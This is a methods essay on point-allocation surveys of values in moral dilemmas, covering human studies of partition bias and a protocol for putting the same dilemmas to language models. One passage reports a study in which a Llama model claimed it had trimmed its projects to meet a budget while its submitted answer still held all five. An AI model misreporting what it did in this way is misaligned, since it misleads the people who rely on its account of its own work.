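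Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, tested a possible compromise in which people gave their most important attribute 100 and rated the rest relative to it. On retest, the same alternative won 91% of the time, compared with 87% for ordinary ratings. Starting with 10 for the least important attribute was much less reliable, at 75%. A researcher could ask respondents to give 100 to their preferred answer to a dilemma, rate the other answers relative to it, and then rescale the ratings to shares. This would spare respondents the arithmetic, but it would also remove the limit on total points, so they could give every answer 100.

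### Fourteen health-care criteria

Van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Does technique matter*, asked 60 Dutch and Canadian students to imagine deciding which new treatments a health system should pay for. The students weighted 14 criteria, such as the severity of the disease and the cost-effectiveness of the treatment. They all rated the criteria from 1 to 5 in a plain list. Each student also used a second technique, before or after the ratings. For 15 of them, the second technique was to rank the criteria and divide 100 points. These 15 worked through small groups of criteria because the researchers thought that dividing 100 points among 14 items at once was too demanding.

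To see whether the technique affected decisions, the researchers combined the weights with existing scores for a treatment. The treatment's average value was between 45% and 47% of the maximum with every technique. This is weak evidence that the technique doesn't matter, because the average weights were close to equal, which keeps the result near the unweighted average of the treatment's scores. An even split gives each criterion about 7 points out of 100, and the students who divided points gave the top criterion an average of 9.2 and the bottom one 5.6.

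When averaged over students, the weights from points and from ratings correlated at 0.83, but within a single student the correlation was only 0.50 on average. Most of this inconsistency seems to come from grouping the criteria, or simply from answering again, rather than from using points. Another 15 students rated the criteria twice, once in the plain list and once in groups, and their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.53.

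Students who divided points after rating the criteria spread them more evenly than students who divided points first. The researchers suspected that people were anchoring on their earlier answers and still forming their preferences as they answered. This matters for anyone who collects ratings and allocations from the same respondents. Brown's students, for example, always rated the statements just before dividing their points.

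Most of the students who ranked the criteria and then divided points among them (69%) preferred this to rating, unlike the participants in the 2000 experiments. Ranking the criteria first may have made dividing the points easier.

### Even division and split categories

People tend to give a little to every option on a list, so how the designer groups the options affects the result. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, call this partition dependence. In one of their studies, people divided a donation among one international charity and four local ones. The international charity got 21% on average, close to a fifth, when all five were listed separately, and 55% when the local charities were grouped under a single heading.

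Xing, Williams and colleagues repeated another of these studies in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (2020), with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where there had been protests over financial aid. Participants divided 100% of the aid budget among six income brackets. Some got a list that split the lower incomes into more brackets, and the rest got one that split the higher incomes into more brackets.

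| Lower incomes divided | Share of aid | Higher incomes divided | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | 32.6% | Up to $75,000 | 49.4% |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000 to $85,000 | 22.5% |
| $30,000 to $45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000 to $100,000 | 13.7% |
| $45,000 to $60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000 to $120,000 | 7.5% |
| $60,000 to $75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000 to $145,000 | 4.7% |
| Over $75,000 | 5.3% | Over $145,000 | 2.2% |

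Families with up to $75,000 got 94.7% of the aid on one list and 49.4% on the other. In a second experiment, 98 people saw both lists side by side, and the last digit of their student number determined which one they filled in. They could see that the brackets were arbitrary, but the figures were still 93.0% and 51.7%. The choice of list affected students who received aid themselves just as much, though they presumably had views on the matter.

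The effect may be smaller in other samples. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the original studies with 607 Americans online. The difference between the lists was 2.12 standard deviations for financial aid, compared with 3.54 in the original study, and 0.43 for the charities, compared with 1.34. Fox and colleagues had found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the options, but Li found no sign of that.

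Similar results exist for weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, some of which were broken down into more detailed attributes. People gave more weight to the more detailed objectives under several weighting techniques. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that this happens because people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. The effect doesn't always appear, however. According to *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), splitting an attribute can also lower its weight. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect in three experiments in which 300 people chose candy from bowls.

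The problem remains if respondents use points to express how likely each answer is to be right, because the way a researcher divides up the possibilities also affects judgments of probability. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2025 study by Ding and Feldman that mostly confirmed this, though with weaker effects.

### Splitting the private request

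Suppose that the designer of the expense-claim dilemma replaces answer C, the private request, with two versions:

- C1: ask them privately to repay it this week
- C2: ask them privately to repay it in instalments

Both versions of C stand for care, and our respondent gave the original 1 point out of 10. If they see the two versions as one idea, they will give that point to whichever they prefer, and care's share will stay at 0.1. But they may feel that each version deserves something, take a point from reporting and answer 5-3-1-1-0, which raises care's share to 0.2.

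| Value | Share with one private request | Share with two | Two-dilemma profile before | Profile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Care | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Caution | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Care now ties with fairness for first place, although the respondent's opinion of having a private word hasn't improved. The arithmetic effect of adding an answer doesn't fully explain this change, because the respondent also changed the ratios between the points given to the other answers.

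For the average of a whole sample, we can turn the idea of starting from equal weights into a simple formula. Let $u_v$ be the share that value $v$ would get if the list had no influence, let $m_v$ be the number of the $J$ answers that stand for it, and let $b$ be the strength of the pull towards even division, from 0 to 1. Then

$$s_v=(1-b)\,u_v+b\,\frac{m_v}{J}$$

Splitting C raises $m_v/J$ for care from 1/4 to 2/5, so care gains $0.15b$ and each of the other values loses $0.05b$. If $b$ is 0.4, care gains 6 points out of 100 even though nobody's opinion has changed.

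The formula is useful for rough planning, but it can't be the whole explanation. An even division would give families with up to $75,000 five sixths of the aid on one list and one sixth on the other. To produce the difference Xing and colleagues found, $b$ would have to be about 0.68, which would make $u_v$ for these families an impossible 119%.

The table of income brackets suggests that people also allocated points by rank. They gave the most to the poorest bracket on their list, whichever it was, and less to each richer one, following the curve typical of point allocations. Families with $75,000 to $85,000 got 22.5% when they were second on the list, while on the other list everyone above $75,000 got a combined 5.3%. If people treat dilemmas the same way, giving about half their points to their favourite answer and a quarter to the next, splitting an answer in two distorts the results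 most when the answer is popular, because its two versions could take both of the top places.

Switching to forced choice wouldn't solve the problem. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein gave 299 people menus of six items, three listed separately and three grouped on one line. They told participants that some of them would receive what they chose. People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose an item from a category when its items were listed separately. Even spreading can't explain this, because a single choice can't be spread. The researchers' later experiments suggest that people take the layout as a hint about what others usually choose. Likewise, a respondent who sees two versions of the private request might infer that most decent people settle such things privately.

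Respondents can also divide the points in two stages, first among broad answers and then among the versions of each. This keeps C1 and C2 from competing separately with reporting, but the designer still has to decide what counts as one broad answer. The second stage also needs careful wording. In *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), a review published by PCI Registered Reports, Leonardo Cohen warned that most people wouldn't understand a second 100% as a division of what they gave the broad answer in the first stage. Cohen suggested making the second set of numbers add up to the first-stage amount, so someone who gave the private request 20 points would then divide those 20.

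### Pool, zeros, totals and order

Ten points can't be split evenly among four answers, so a respondent with no preference has to write something like 3-3-2-2, and the researcher records a small preference that doesn't exist. A pool of 12 can be split evenly among two, three, four or six answers, and a pool of 100 among two, four, five or ten.

A larger pool of points allows finer answers, but many people probably give up much of that precision by sticking to round numbers. There are 176,851 ways to divide 100 points among four answers, compared with 286 for 10 points. Someone who divides 100 points using only multiples of 10 also has just 286 possibilities.

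There seems to be no experiment that compares 10 points with 100 on the same dilemmas. The closest evidence is from *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023), in which 180 students in Zurich voted on the same 24 city projects in six formats, including dividing 5 points and dividing 10 points. The students thought that 10 points and ranking five projects captured their preferences best, and that ranking and simple approval were easiest. When they had to recommend a format to a city, they clearly favoured ranking. These opinions don't show which format was most accurate. The task also differs from a dilemma because a city can build several projects at once.

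A longer list makes the task harder and leaves fewer points for each answer. With ten answers and 10 points, someone who gives every answer a point has none left to show which they prefer. Van Til and colleagues grouped their 14 criteria for this reason, but they didn't test whether a shorter list would have given better weights. Four or five answers seems a sensible limit for a dilemma, though this is a judgment rather than a research finding.

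Banning zeros forces people to give points to answers they reject. It also limits the favourite to 7 points out of 10 when there are three other answers. Researchers can instead tell people that zeros are allowed. The instructions in the financial-aid studies said that people could give any bracket 0% or 100%, so that nobody would assume every bracket deserved something. People still spread the money. Neither team ran a version without that sentence, so we don't know whether it helped. Survey software such as Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio* can require a number in every box, so a typed zero shows that the respondent didn't overlook the answer.

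The same program can show a running total, which should prevent errors in addition. Such errors are common without one. Xing and colleagues had people write down their percentages and reminded them that these had to add up to 100, yet they excluded 27 of 261 people, about one in ten, because the total was wrong. (The results stayed the same when they included everyone whose answers they could interpret.)

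People also seem to like seeing the total. Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, tested a voting website with 27 students. Asked which display was most helpful, 68% chose the fullest one, which had two bars showing points used and points left. Nobody chose the version without bars. The students had just used the fullest display to divide their points, so familiarity may explain some of this preference. Showing the remainder could also have a drawback if people drop their last points on any answer just to finish, as some of the quadratic voters may have done with leftover credits.

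The order of the answers may affect how people allocate points, but the direction is unclear. Someone who works down the list might give many points to the first answers and run short, or might have points left over for the last one. There seems to be no experiment on this with people who divide points among answers to a dilemma. Tannenbaum and colleagues moved the grouped line from the top of the menu to the bottom and found no reliable change in the effect of grouping, but their participants picked single items. The safest choice is to show each respondent the answers in a random order, so that any position effect doesn't favour the same answer throughout the sample, though it can still affect each person's allocation.

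### Checks before the main survey

Before collecting data, the designer should count how many answers stand for each value in each dilemma and merge answers that differ only in detail. A few people who don't know which value each answer stands for can help by marking pairs of answers they would describe as the same action.

The next step is to deliberately split one answer into two. Half of a pilot sample gets the original list, and the other half gets a list with two versions of the private request. If care gains points in the second half, the designer knows roughly how much the profile depends on the wording of the list. This takes a fairly large pilot. If people's shares for care have a standard deviation of 0.2, each half needs about 175 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.06.

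A practice dilemma can include an answer that almost nobody could sincerely support, such as taking some money from the petty cash as well. If it gets any points, that is probably because it was on the list. Under the formula for even division, an answer that nobody wants gets a share of $b/J$, so an average of 4% on a list of five answers would mean $b$ is about 0.2. It is better to leave this answer out of the real dilemmas, because it would take up a place on the list and might make the other answers look better.

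The pilot can also randomly assign people to divide either 12 or 100 points, and to give ratings either before or after the allocation. If the answers appear in random order, the designer can check whether an answer gets more points at the top of the list than at the bottom.

Finally, some respondents should do the same dilemmas again after a week or two. The designer can then count how many give the most points to the same value both times. If many don't, it is safer to report group averages than to tell people their own highest value.

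## Giving the task to a language model

A researcher can give a language model the same dilemma hundreds of times. Fatigue doesn't affect its answers, and neither do its earlier answers if each request starts a new conversation. Some checks that would take hundreds of people, such as splitting an option in two to see whether the value it represents gains points, therefore take little time and money. But a model's answers can change with details that few people would notice, such as whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers, so the researcher has to control more of the procedure.

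### A protocol for collecting allocations

A prompt for the expense-claim dilemma could read:

> An employee finds out that a colleague who supports a sick parent has falsified an expense claim. Divide exactly 10 points among the four actions below, according to how strongly you would recommend each one. Use whole numbers. An action may get 0 points or all 10.
>
> K: Say nothing.
> R: Seek advice without naming the colleague.
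> M: Report it.
> T: Ask the colleague privately to repay it.
>
> Reply only with a JSON object that maps K, R, M and T to their points.

JSON is a plain-text format that a program can read. The prompt contains no sample numbers because a model might copy them. It has the model advise an employee because a model has no colleagues of its own and may decline to answer for itself. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025), Mistral's model declined to make a personal decision about the trolley problem. Asking for a recommendation avoids this problem, but the points then describe the model's advice, which may differ from what it would do if it had to act.

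The rest of the procedure could go like this:

1. Use the same wording for every model, and treat any change as a new questionnaire.
2. Have a program check that each reply contains all four letters, that the numbers are whole and not negative, and that they add up to 10.
3. Decide in advance what to do with replies that fail. One reasonable rule is to save the reply, ask again in a new conversation up to twice, and report how many first replies failed.
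4. Count refusals separately from wrong totals.
5. Shuffle the answers and their letters independently. Four answers have only 24 orders, so it is practical to use them all.
6. Write at least three paraphrases of the dilemma with the same facts.
7. Run every combination more than once. With 24 orders, three paraphrases and two runs, each dilemma yields 144 replies.
8. Record the exact model version, the date, the software that sent the requests, any standing instructions to the model, the temperature, whether the model reasoned before answering, and the full text of every reply.

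These 144 replies all come from one respondent. More runs measure this model's behavior under these settings more precisely, but they don't add models to the sample.

The program should add up the points because the total a model reports can be wrong. The closest evidence is in *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025), which tested three open models on selecting city projects within a budget. The models picked whole projects rather than dividing points. Between 42% and 100% of the replies had the right format and stayed within the budget, depending on the model and the instructions. One reply from a Llama model stated that its five projects cost about $816,000, over the $500,000 limit, and that it had cut the list to three, but the submitted answer still had all five. Dividing 10 points is much easier, and models have improved since, so failures are probably rarer now, but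 the check takes almost no effort to add.

Rescaling an invalid reply such as 6-3-2-0, which adds up to 11 instead of 10, assumes that the proportions are right and only the total is wrong. But a single number may equally well be wrong, in which case the correct reply could be 6-3-1-0 or 5-3-2-0.

The rule for refusals can matter even more. Suppose a model is asked to pick one answer 100 times, and it picks reporting 60 times and refuses 40 times. If the researcher drops the refusals, reporting gets 100%. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, instead split each invalid reply equally among all the options, which would give reporting 70% and the other three answers 10% each. Neither figure shows that the model refused 40 times, so it is best to publish the raw counts as well.

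### Stated allocations, choice frequencies and token probabilities

The protocol collects stated allocations, the points a model writes out when asked to divide them. Many studies of models' values instead repeat a forced choice and count how often the model picks each answer (the choice frequency), or look at the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. A model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before the software draws one. If the reply has to be a single letter, the researcher can read the probability of each answer's letter directly.

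All three measures can be written as shares that add up to 1, so it is easy to confuse them. Here is how one model could produce very different shares for the expense claim:

| Measure | Report | Say nothing | Private request | Seek advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated allocation of 6-3-1-0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Token probability | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Choice frequency in 20 runs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

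If the software draws tokens with these probabilities, the chance that all 20 choices are "report" is $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%. The model would then have stated 6-3-1-0 and chosen reporting every time.

The same thing can happen when the token probabilities do match the stated allocation. As *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) explains, the temperature setting changes the probabilities before the draw. If the original probability of answer $i$ is $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

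$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the original probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of reporting rises from 0.6 to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.97 at 0.2. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the model reports the colleague every time. A choice frequency therefore means little unless the researcher also gives the temperature.

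Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models often make lopsided choices even when told to vary them. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with 45% probability and "0" otherwise, and it answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate requests. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference, and seven other models also nearly always gave whichever answer had the higher requested probability. In a more realistic problem about assigning genetic data to one of two genes, five models correctly worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never answered A.

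Those models were told to follow certain odds, so giving the same answer every time was a mistake. A model that always recommends reporting the colleague isn't making this mistake, because nobody asked it to vary its advice. But the experiment makes it unsafe to infer a stated allocation from choice frequencies, or the other way round. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar gap for travel destinations. Repeated single choices produced hardly any variety, while a stated distribution covered 34 or 35 destinations. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), extra training reduced this kind of gap by 80 to 91% for draws from an imaginary urn, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

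Asking for many choices in a single reply may be quicker, but it lets the model adjust later choices based on earlier ones. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a version that requests 30 at once. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers per reply, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than chance would produce. Ten such choices are more like a stated allocation written out item by item than ten independent decisions.

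A choice frequency becomes more precise with more separate requests. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the probability of the choice and $N$ is the number of requests. When $p$ is near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 40 requests and 3.5 points with 200. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used 200 requests for each condition.

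### Reading a choice from the first token

Token probabilities avoid this sampling error because a single request gives the whole distribution. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used token probabilities to test whether five models rank moral principles consistently. Each prompt described two wrongs, such as a physical harm and an act of disloyalty, numbered them 1 and 2, and asked for only the number of the worse one.

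The companies' interfaces returned the most likely first tokens with their probabilities, from 5 tokens for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek to 20 for Gemini. The researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and divided each by their sum:

$$P(1)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

This worked well here because the two numbers had at least 98% of the total probability, on average, in every model. It could be misleading for a model that tends to refuse. Suppose the letters for our four answers have probabilities of 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0, and the other 0.90 goes to "I", the first word of "I can't choose". Dividing by the sum of 0.10 gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which hides the fact that the model would refuse nine times out of ten. Researchers should therefore report the sum too.

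Some models treat the answer "A" and "A" with a space in front as different tokens. Shen and colleagues found that the choice between them could change a model's top answer on more than half of the questions, so they counted both.

The method also excludes many models. Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide the probabilities, and they switched off reasoning in the models that had it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that reasons first may settle on an answer in its reasoning. In that case, the probabilities at the end describe how the model reports its decision. First-token probabilities therefore measure quick answers, which may differ from those the same model gives after reasoning.

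Wasson and colleagues used seven principles, which make 21 pairs. They wrote six sets of these pairs, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and presented each set to the five models in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of the 60, a single ranking of the principles agreed with the more likely choice in every pair. Only 8 met a stricter standard, that every choice follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90%. Only 13 fitted the looser idea that a model holds several rankings and uses a different one each time.

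When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all its sets, four of the five models came out with a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Averaging can produce such a ranking even when a model's choices form a circle in every set. In one set of an invented example, a model picks harm over unfairness with a probability of 0.9, unfairness over disloyalty with 0.7, and disloyalty over harm with 0.6. In another set, the probabilities for the same choices are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which form a circle in the opposite direction. The averages are 0.65 for harm over unfairness, 0.55 for unfairness over disloyalty and 0.65 for harm over disloyalty, so they rank harm first, unfairness second and disloyalty third, an order the model followed in neither set.

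A profile of average points can mislead in the same way, so it helps to check how many individual dilemmas give the same order as the profile. Some disagreement is reasonable because the details of a case can matter, but a change caused by the order of the options is much harder to justify. In 26 of the 30 pairs of sets that differed only in option order, either the ranking changed or the choices in both sets failed to form a ranking, but in different ways.

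### When shuffling hides a position effect

Researchers usually deal with position effects by shuffling the options and averaging. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this can make a model that answers by position look as if it weighs the options equally. They gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas, 40 times per dilemma, and swapped the options half of the time. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, 20 in each order. Each option therefore got 50%, the same result as for a model that rated the two equally good.

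To detect this, Won and colleagues counted the dilemmas on which a model's most frequent letter stayed the same after the swap. An indifferent model would keep the same letter about a third of the time by chance. Opus kept it on 11 of the 18 dilemmas (61%) when run through Anthropic's subscription software, but on 39% through the direct interface and 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept it on all 18, which also fell to 22% with reasoning.

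The software also affected refusals. Opus refused 10% of requests through the direct interface and none through the subscription software, so the protocol records how requests reached the model, along with the model's name. The researchers claim only that the earlier answers mostly reflected letters, not that the answers with reasoning show the model's true values.

Their dilemmas had two options and no points, but the same problem would arise when a model divides points. A model might always give 6 points to the first answer on the list, 3 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the fourth. Over all 24 orders, every answer would average 2.5 points, and the researcher would report that the model is neutral among fairness, loyalty, care and caution. The easiest way to detect this is to average the points by position as well as by answer, which here would give 6, 3, 1 and 0 for the four positions.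 Another sign is that the entropy is 1.30 within each reply but 2, the maximum, for the averaged shares.

Labels can matter as much as positions. Oh and Demberg (*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, 2025) repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car should spare. With the small model Llama 2, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all apparent preferences, because the model then chose "(B)" in nearly every valid reply. Shen and colleagues found label and order effects in a range of open models, though larger models were more stable. Newer models may be more stable still, but the results for Opus and for the five models in the transitivity study are recent enough that checking for label and order effects is still necessary.

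### Adding options

A model's apparent values can also depend on how many options it is given. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 dilemmas with up to six actions, each standing for a different moral principle. They asked models to accept or reject a single action, and then to choose from two, three or all six. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action when there were alternatives, but accepted it fairly often when it appeared alone. Llama 3 70B did the reverse with authority, often choosing that action from a longer list but rejecting it when it was the only one offered.

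The researchers treat both results as inconsistency, but the first may not be. Someone can approve of an action and still prefer another, as our respondent did with the private request. The result for authority is harder to explain. If a model rejected every action on its own and picked the least bad when it had to choose, it should also reject the actions it picks less often.

A more direct test for an allocation is to remove one answer and see whether the ratios among the others stay the same. Splitting an answer in two is also worth trying, since a model may have learned from budgets and surveys to divide evenly, as people tend to do.

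### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

The nearest application to point allocation is *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The prompt told each model that it was a public policy expert, described the country's main problems and gave a very long list of 72 subcategories in 12 areas. The percentages had to add up to exactly 100. Each model did this six times per country at a temperature of 0.7, which made 48 budgets in all.

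The models gave pensions an average of 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, while pensions make up 40 to 45% of actual social spending in Europe. Claude gave pensions the most (25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany) and GPT-4o the least (7.9% and 8.0%). The models also gave housing about four times its actual share and employment about twice its share.

Some of these figures varied a lot between runs. DeepSeek's share for Spanish pensions ranged from 12 to 20%, and its share for health from 7 to 24%. Claude's share for pensions stayed between 24 and 26% for Spain but ranged from 15 to 26% for Germany. Grok gave social inclusion in Germany 5% in all six runs. So a model can be stable on one question and unstable on a very similar one, and a single run is not enough.

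The models may have given pensions low shares partly because only 5 of the 72 subcategories were for pensions. A model that divided the money evenly among the subcategories would give pensions 6.9%. The table compares even division with the models' averages, using the Spanish figure where the study reports the countries separately.

| Area | Subcategories | Even division | Models' average | Actual share |
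|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 5 | 6.9% | 15.3% | 40–45% |
| Health | 11 | 15.3% | 18.6% | 25–30% |
| Housing | 7 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 1–3% |
| Employment | 7 | 9.7% | 11.2% | 5–6% |
| Family | 6 | 8.3% | 5.9% | 8–10% |

For pensions, health and housing, the models' average lies between even division and the actual share, as we would expect if the models started from real budgets and moved towards an even split. In the last section's formula for even division, a pull $b$ between 0.73 and 0.87 would produce all three averages. Employment and family don't fit, because their averages don't lie between the even and actual shares.

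Dividing the points evenly could therefore explain most of the shortfall in pensions, and nearly all of it for GPT-4o, whose allocation was only one percentage point above an even split. It can't explain why Claude gave Spanish pensions almost four times their even share. To find out how much the list affects the results, someone would have to rerun the study with pensions as a single item or split into ten.

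Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest instead that models reflect public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That may be right, but the Spanish prompt mentioned youth unemployment and the housing crisis, so the models could have been responding to the question. The comparison with actual spending is also uneven. The actual shares for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to roughly 94%, leaving about 6% for education, the environment, justice and the other areas that the models also had to fund. Any model that gave those areas a substantial share would have to give pensions less than their actual share.

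The study's statistical tests make the differences between models look more certain than they are. With six runs per model, the test statistic for comparing two models can't exceed 36, but the reported values for pensions are 555 and 628. The researchers evidently counted every subcategory in every run as a separate observation, even though the percentages in one budget depend on one another. With a correct count, smaller differences might not be significant, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions still would be, since Claude never went below 24% and GPT-4o averaged 7.9%.

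### Percentages of moral decisions and scores without a total

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment to following universal ethical principles. Neuman and colleagues asked each of eight models to estimate what percentage of its difficult moral decisions falls at each stage. The models put most of their own decisions at the two highest stages and spread people's decisions more widely across all six.

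These percentages have a fixed total, as allocated points do, but a model dividing points among answers judges the case in front of it, while here it had to estimate the frequency of decisions it has no record of. Kohlberg's stages are also explicitly ordered from least to most developed, so the flattering answer is obvious. Neuman and colleagues sensibly treat the result as evidence of how models present themselves, not of how well they reason. To check the percentages, a researcher could have the models explain their choices in many dilemmas, ask people to assign each explanation to a stage, and compare the resulting proportions with the models' estimates.

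O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025), in *The Morality of Probability*, come closer to our task in subject matter but not in format. They gave six models 18 dilemmas, each with five outcomes representing care, virtue, utilitarian, deontological (duty-based) and libertarian values. The models ranked the outcomes and scored each from 0 to 100 for how moral it was. The average scores were 88.6 for care, 87.7 for virtue, 85.5 for utilitarian, 81.5 for deontological and 61.0 for libertarian outcomes. The scores are agreement ratings with no fixed total, and these averages add up to about 404.

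The ranks sometimes gave a different order from the scores. For GPT-4.1, utilitarian outcomes came fourth by average score but got more first places than any other kind. Both can be true because an outcome that beats its rival by 90 to 88 in two dilemmas and loses by 60 to 88 in a third wins more often but has the lower average. A researcher who had only the scores could easily conclude that GPT-4.1 puts utilitarian outcomes near the bottom, and miss how often it puts them first.

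Dividing the five averages by their total, 404, would turn them into shares of 22%, 22%, 21%, 20% and 15%. The models never had to take a point from one outcome to give it to another, so these shares would not show that they had almost no priorities.

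## Comparing people's allocations with a model's

No published study seems to have asked people and language models to divide points among the same answers to the same moral dilemmas. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and models divide goods and money among several recipients. The models often favoured a different mix of fairness and efficiency than people did. But participants in that study answered each problem by dividing the goods or money, whereas our respondents divide points to show how much they support each of several answers.

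*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes an online study that will ask people to say who should get scarce humanitarian aid, using 27 dilemmas in six languages. So far, only 12 people have tried it, all in internal testing, and six finished. The accompanying statistical model has been trained only on simulated respondents, and Nowak doesn't compare people with language models.

The evidence therefore comes from studies in which people and models sorted statements, chose between patients or gave verdicts. How to interpret it depends on whether one compares a model with individual people or with their average, because the average of many people's responses can be quite different from any individual's.

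### When the average matches nobody

Suppose the expense-claim dilemma had only two answers, reporting the claim and saying nothing. If half of a population gives all 10 points to reporting and the other half gives all 10 to saying nothing, the mean allocation is 5-5. A model that answers 5-5 matches the mean, even though nobody in the population divided the points that way.

To put numbers on this, we need a distance between two profiles. A simple one is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares:

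$$D(s,t)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}|s_j-t_j|$$

The distance between two profiles is the proportion of the points that would have to move to turn one into the other. If our respondent divides the points 6-3-1-0 and a model divides them 4-1-4-1, the differences as proportions of the total are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is half their sum of 0.8, or 0.4, so moving 4 of the 10 points would make the allocations identical. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that have no points on the same answers.

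In the divided population, the model's 5-5 allocation is at a distance of 0 from the mean and 0.5 from every person. The average distance from people doesn't distinguish the model from a person, because two people picked at random are also 0.5 apart on average. They agree completely half of the time and disagree completely the other half.

Comparing whole distributions reveals the mismatch, even though the averages match perfectly. We treat each possible allocation as a separate outcome, count how often it occurs, and apply the same formula to those frequencies. Among people, 10-0 and 0-10 each have a frequency of 0.5, and 5-5 has a frequency of 0. For the model, 5-5 has a frequency of 1. The distance is half of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, which is 1. This is the largest possible distance, because people and the model have no allocation in common.

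This version is too strict in that it counts 9-1 as completely different from 10-0. A less strict measure, the earth mover's distance, pairs each of the model's answers with a person's answer so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and reports that average. The table applies all three measures to the divided population.

| What the model answers | Distance between means | Distance between distributions | Average distance in the best pairing |
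|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5 every time | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10-0 every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9-1 in half of the runs, 1-9 in the rest | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10-0 in half of the runs, 0-10 in the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we judge models by how close their mean allocation is to the population's, a model that always answers 5-5 does much better than one that always answers 10-0, even though half of the population also answers 10-0.

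Averaging over people raises the entropy, just as averaging over dilemmas does. Suppose everyone divides 10 points 7-1-1-1 among four answers, and each answer is the favourite of a quarter of the population. The mean is 2.5 points for every answer, with an entropy of 2, while each person's allocation has an entropy of only 1.36. A model that answers 7-1-1-1 concentrates its points exactly as much as each person does, but a researcher who compares it with the mean would wrongly conclude that it concentrates them far more than people do.

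### Why repeated runs are not a sample of people

The last row of the table looks like a perfect match, but it hides a difference between one respondent who keeps changing their mind and many respondents who disagree. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a paper on using models in place of human raters, separates the two with a standard formula. If $y$ is a response and $h$ is the person who gives it, then

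$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}_h[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid h)]+\mathrm{Var}_h(\mathbb{E}[y\mid h])$$

The first term is how much each person's answers vary when they repeat the task, averaged over people. The second is how much people differ from one another. In the divided population, the share for reporting has a variance of 0.25. If each person would repeat their own answer next week, all of that variance is in the second term. The model that switches between 10-0 and 0-10 also has a variance of 0.25, but all of it is in the first term because the model is a single respondent.

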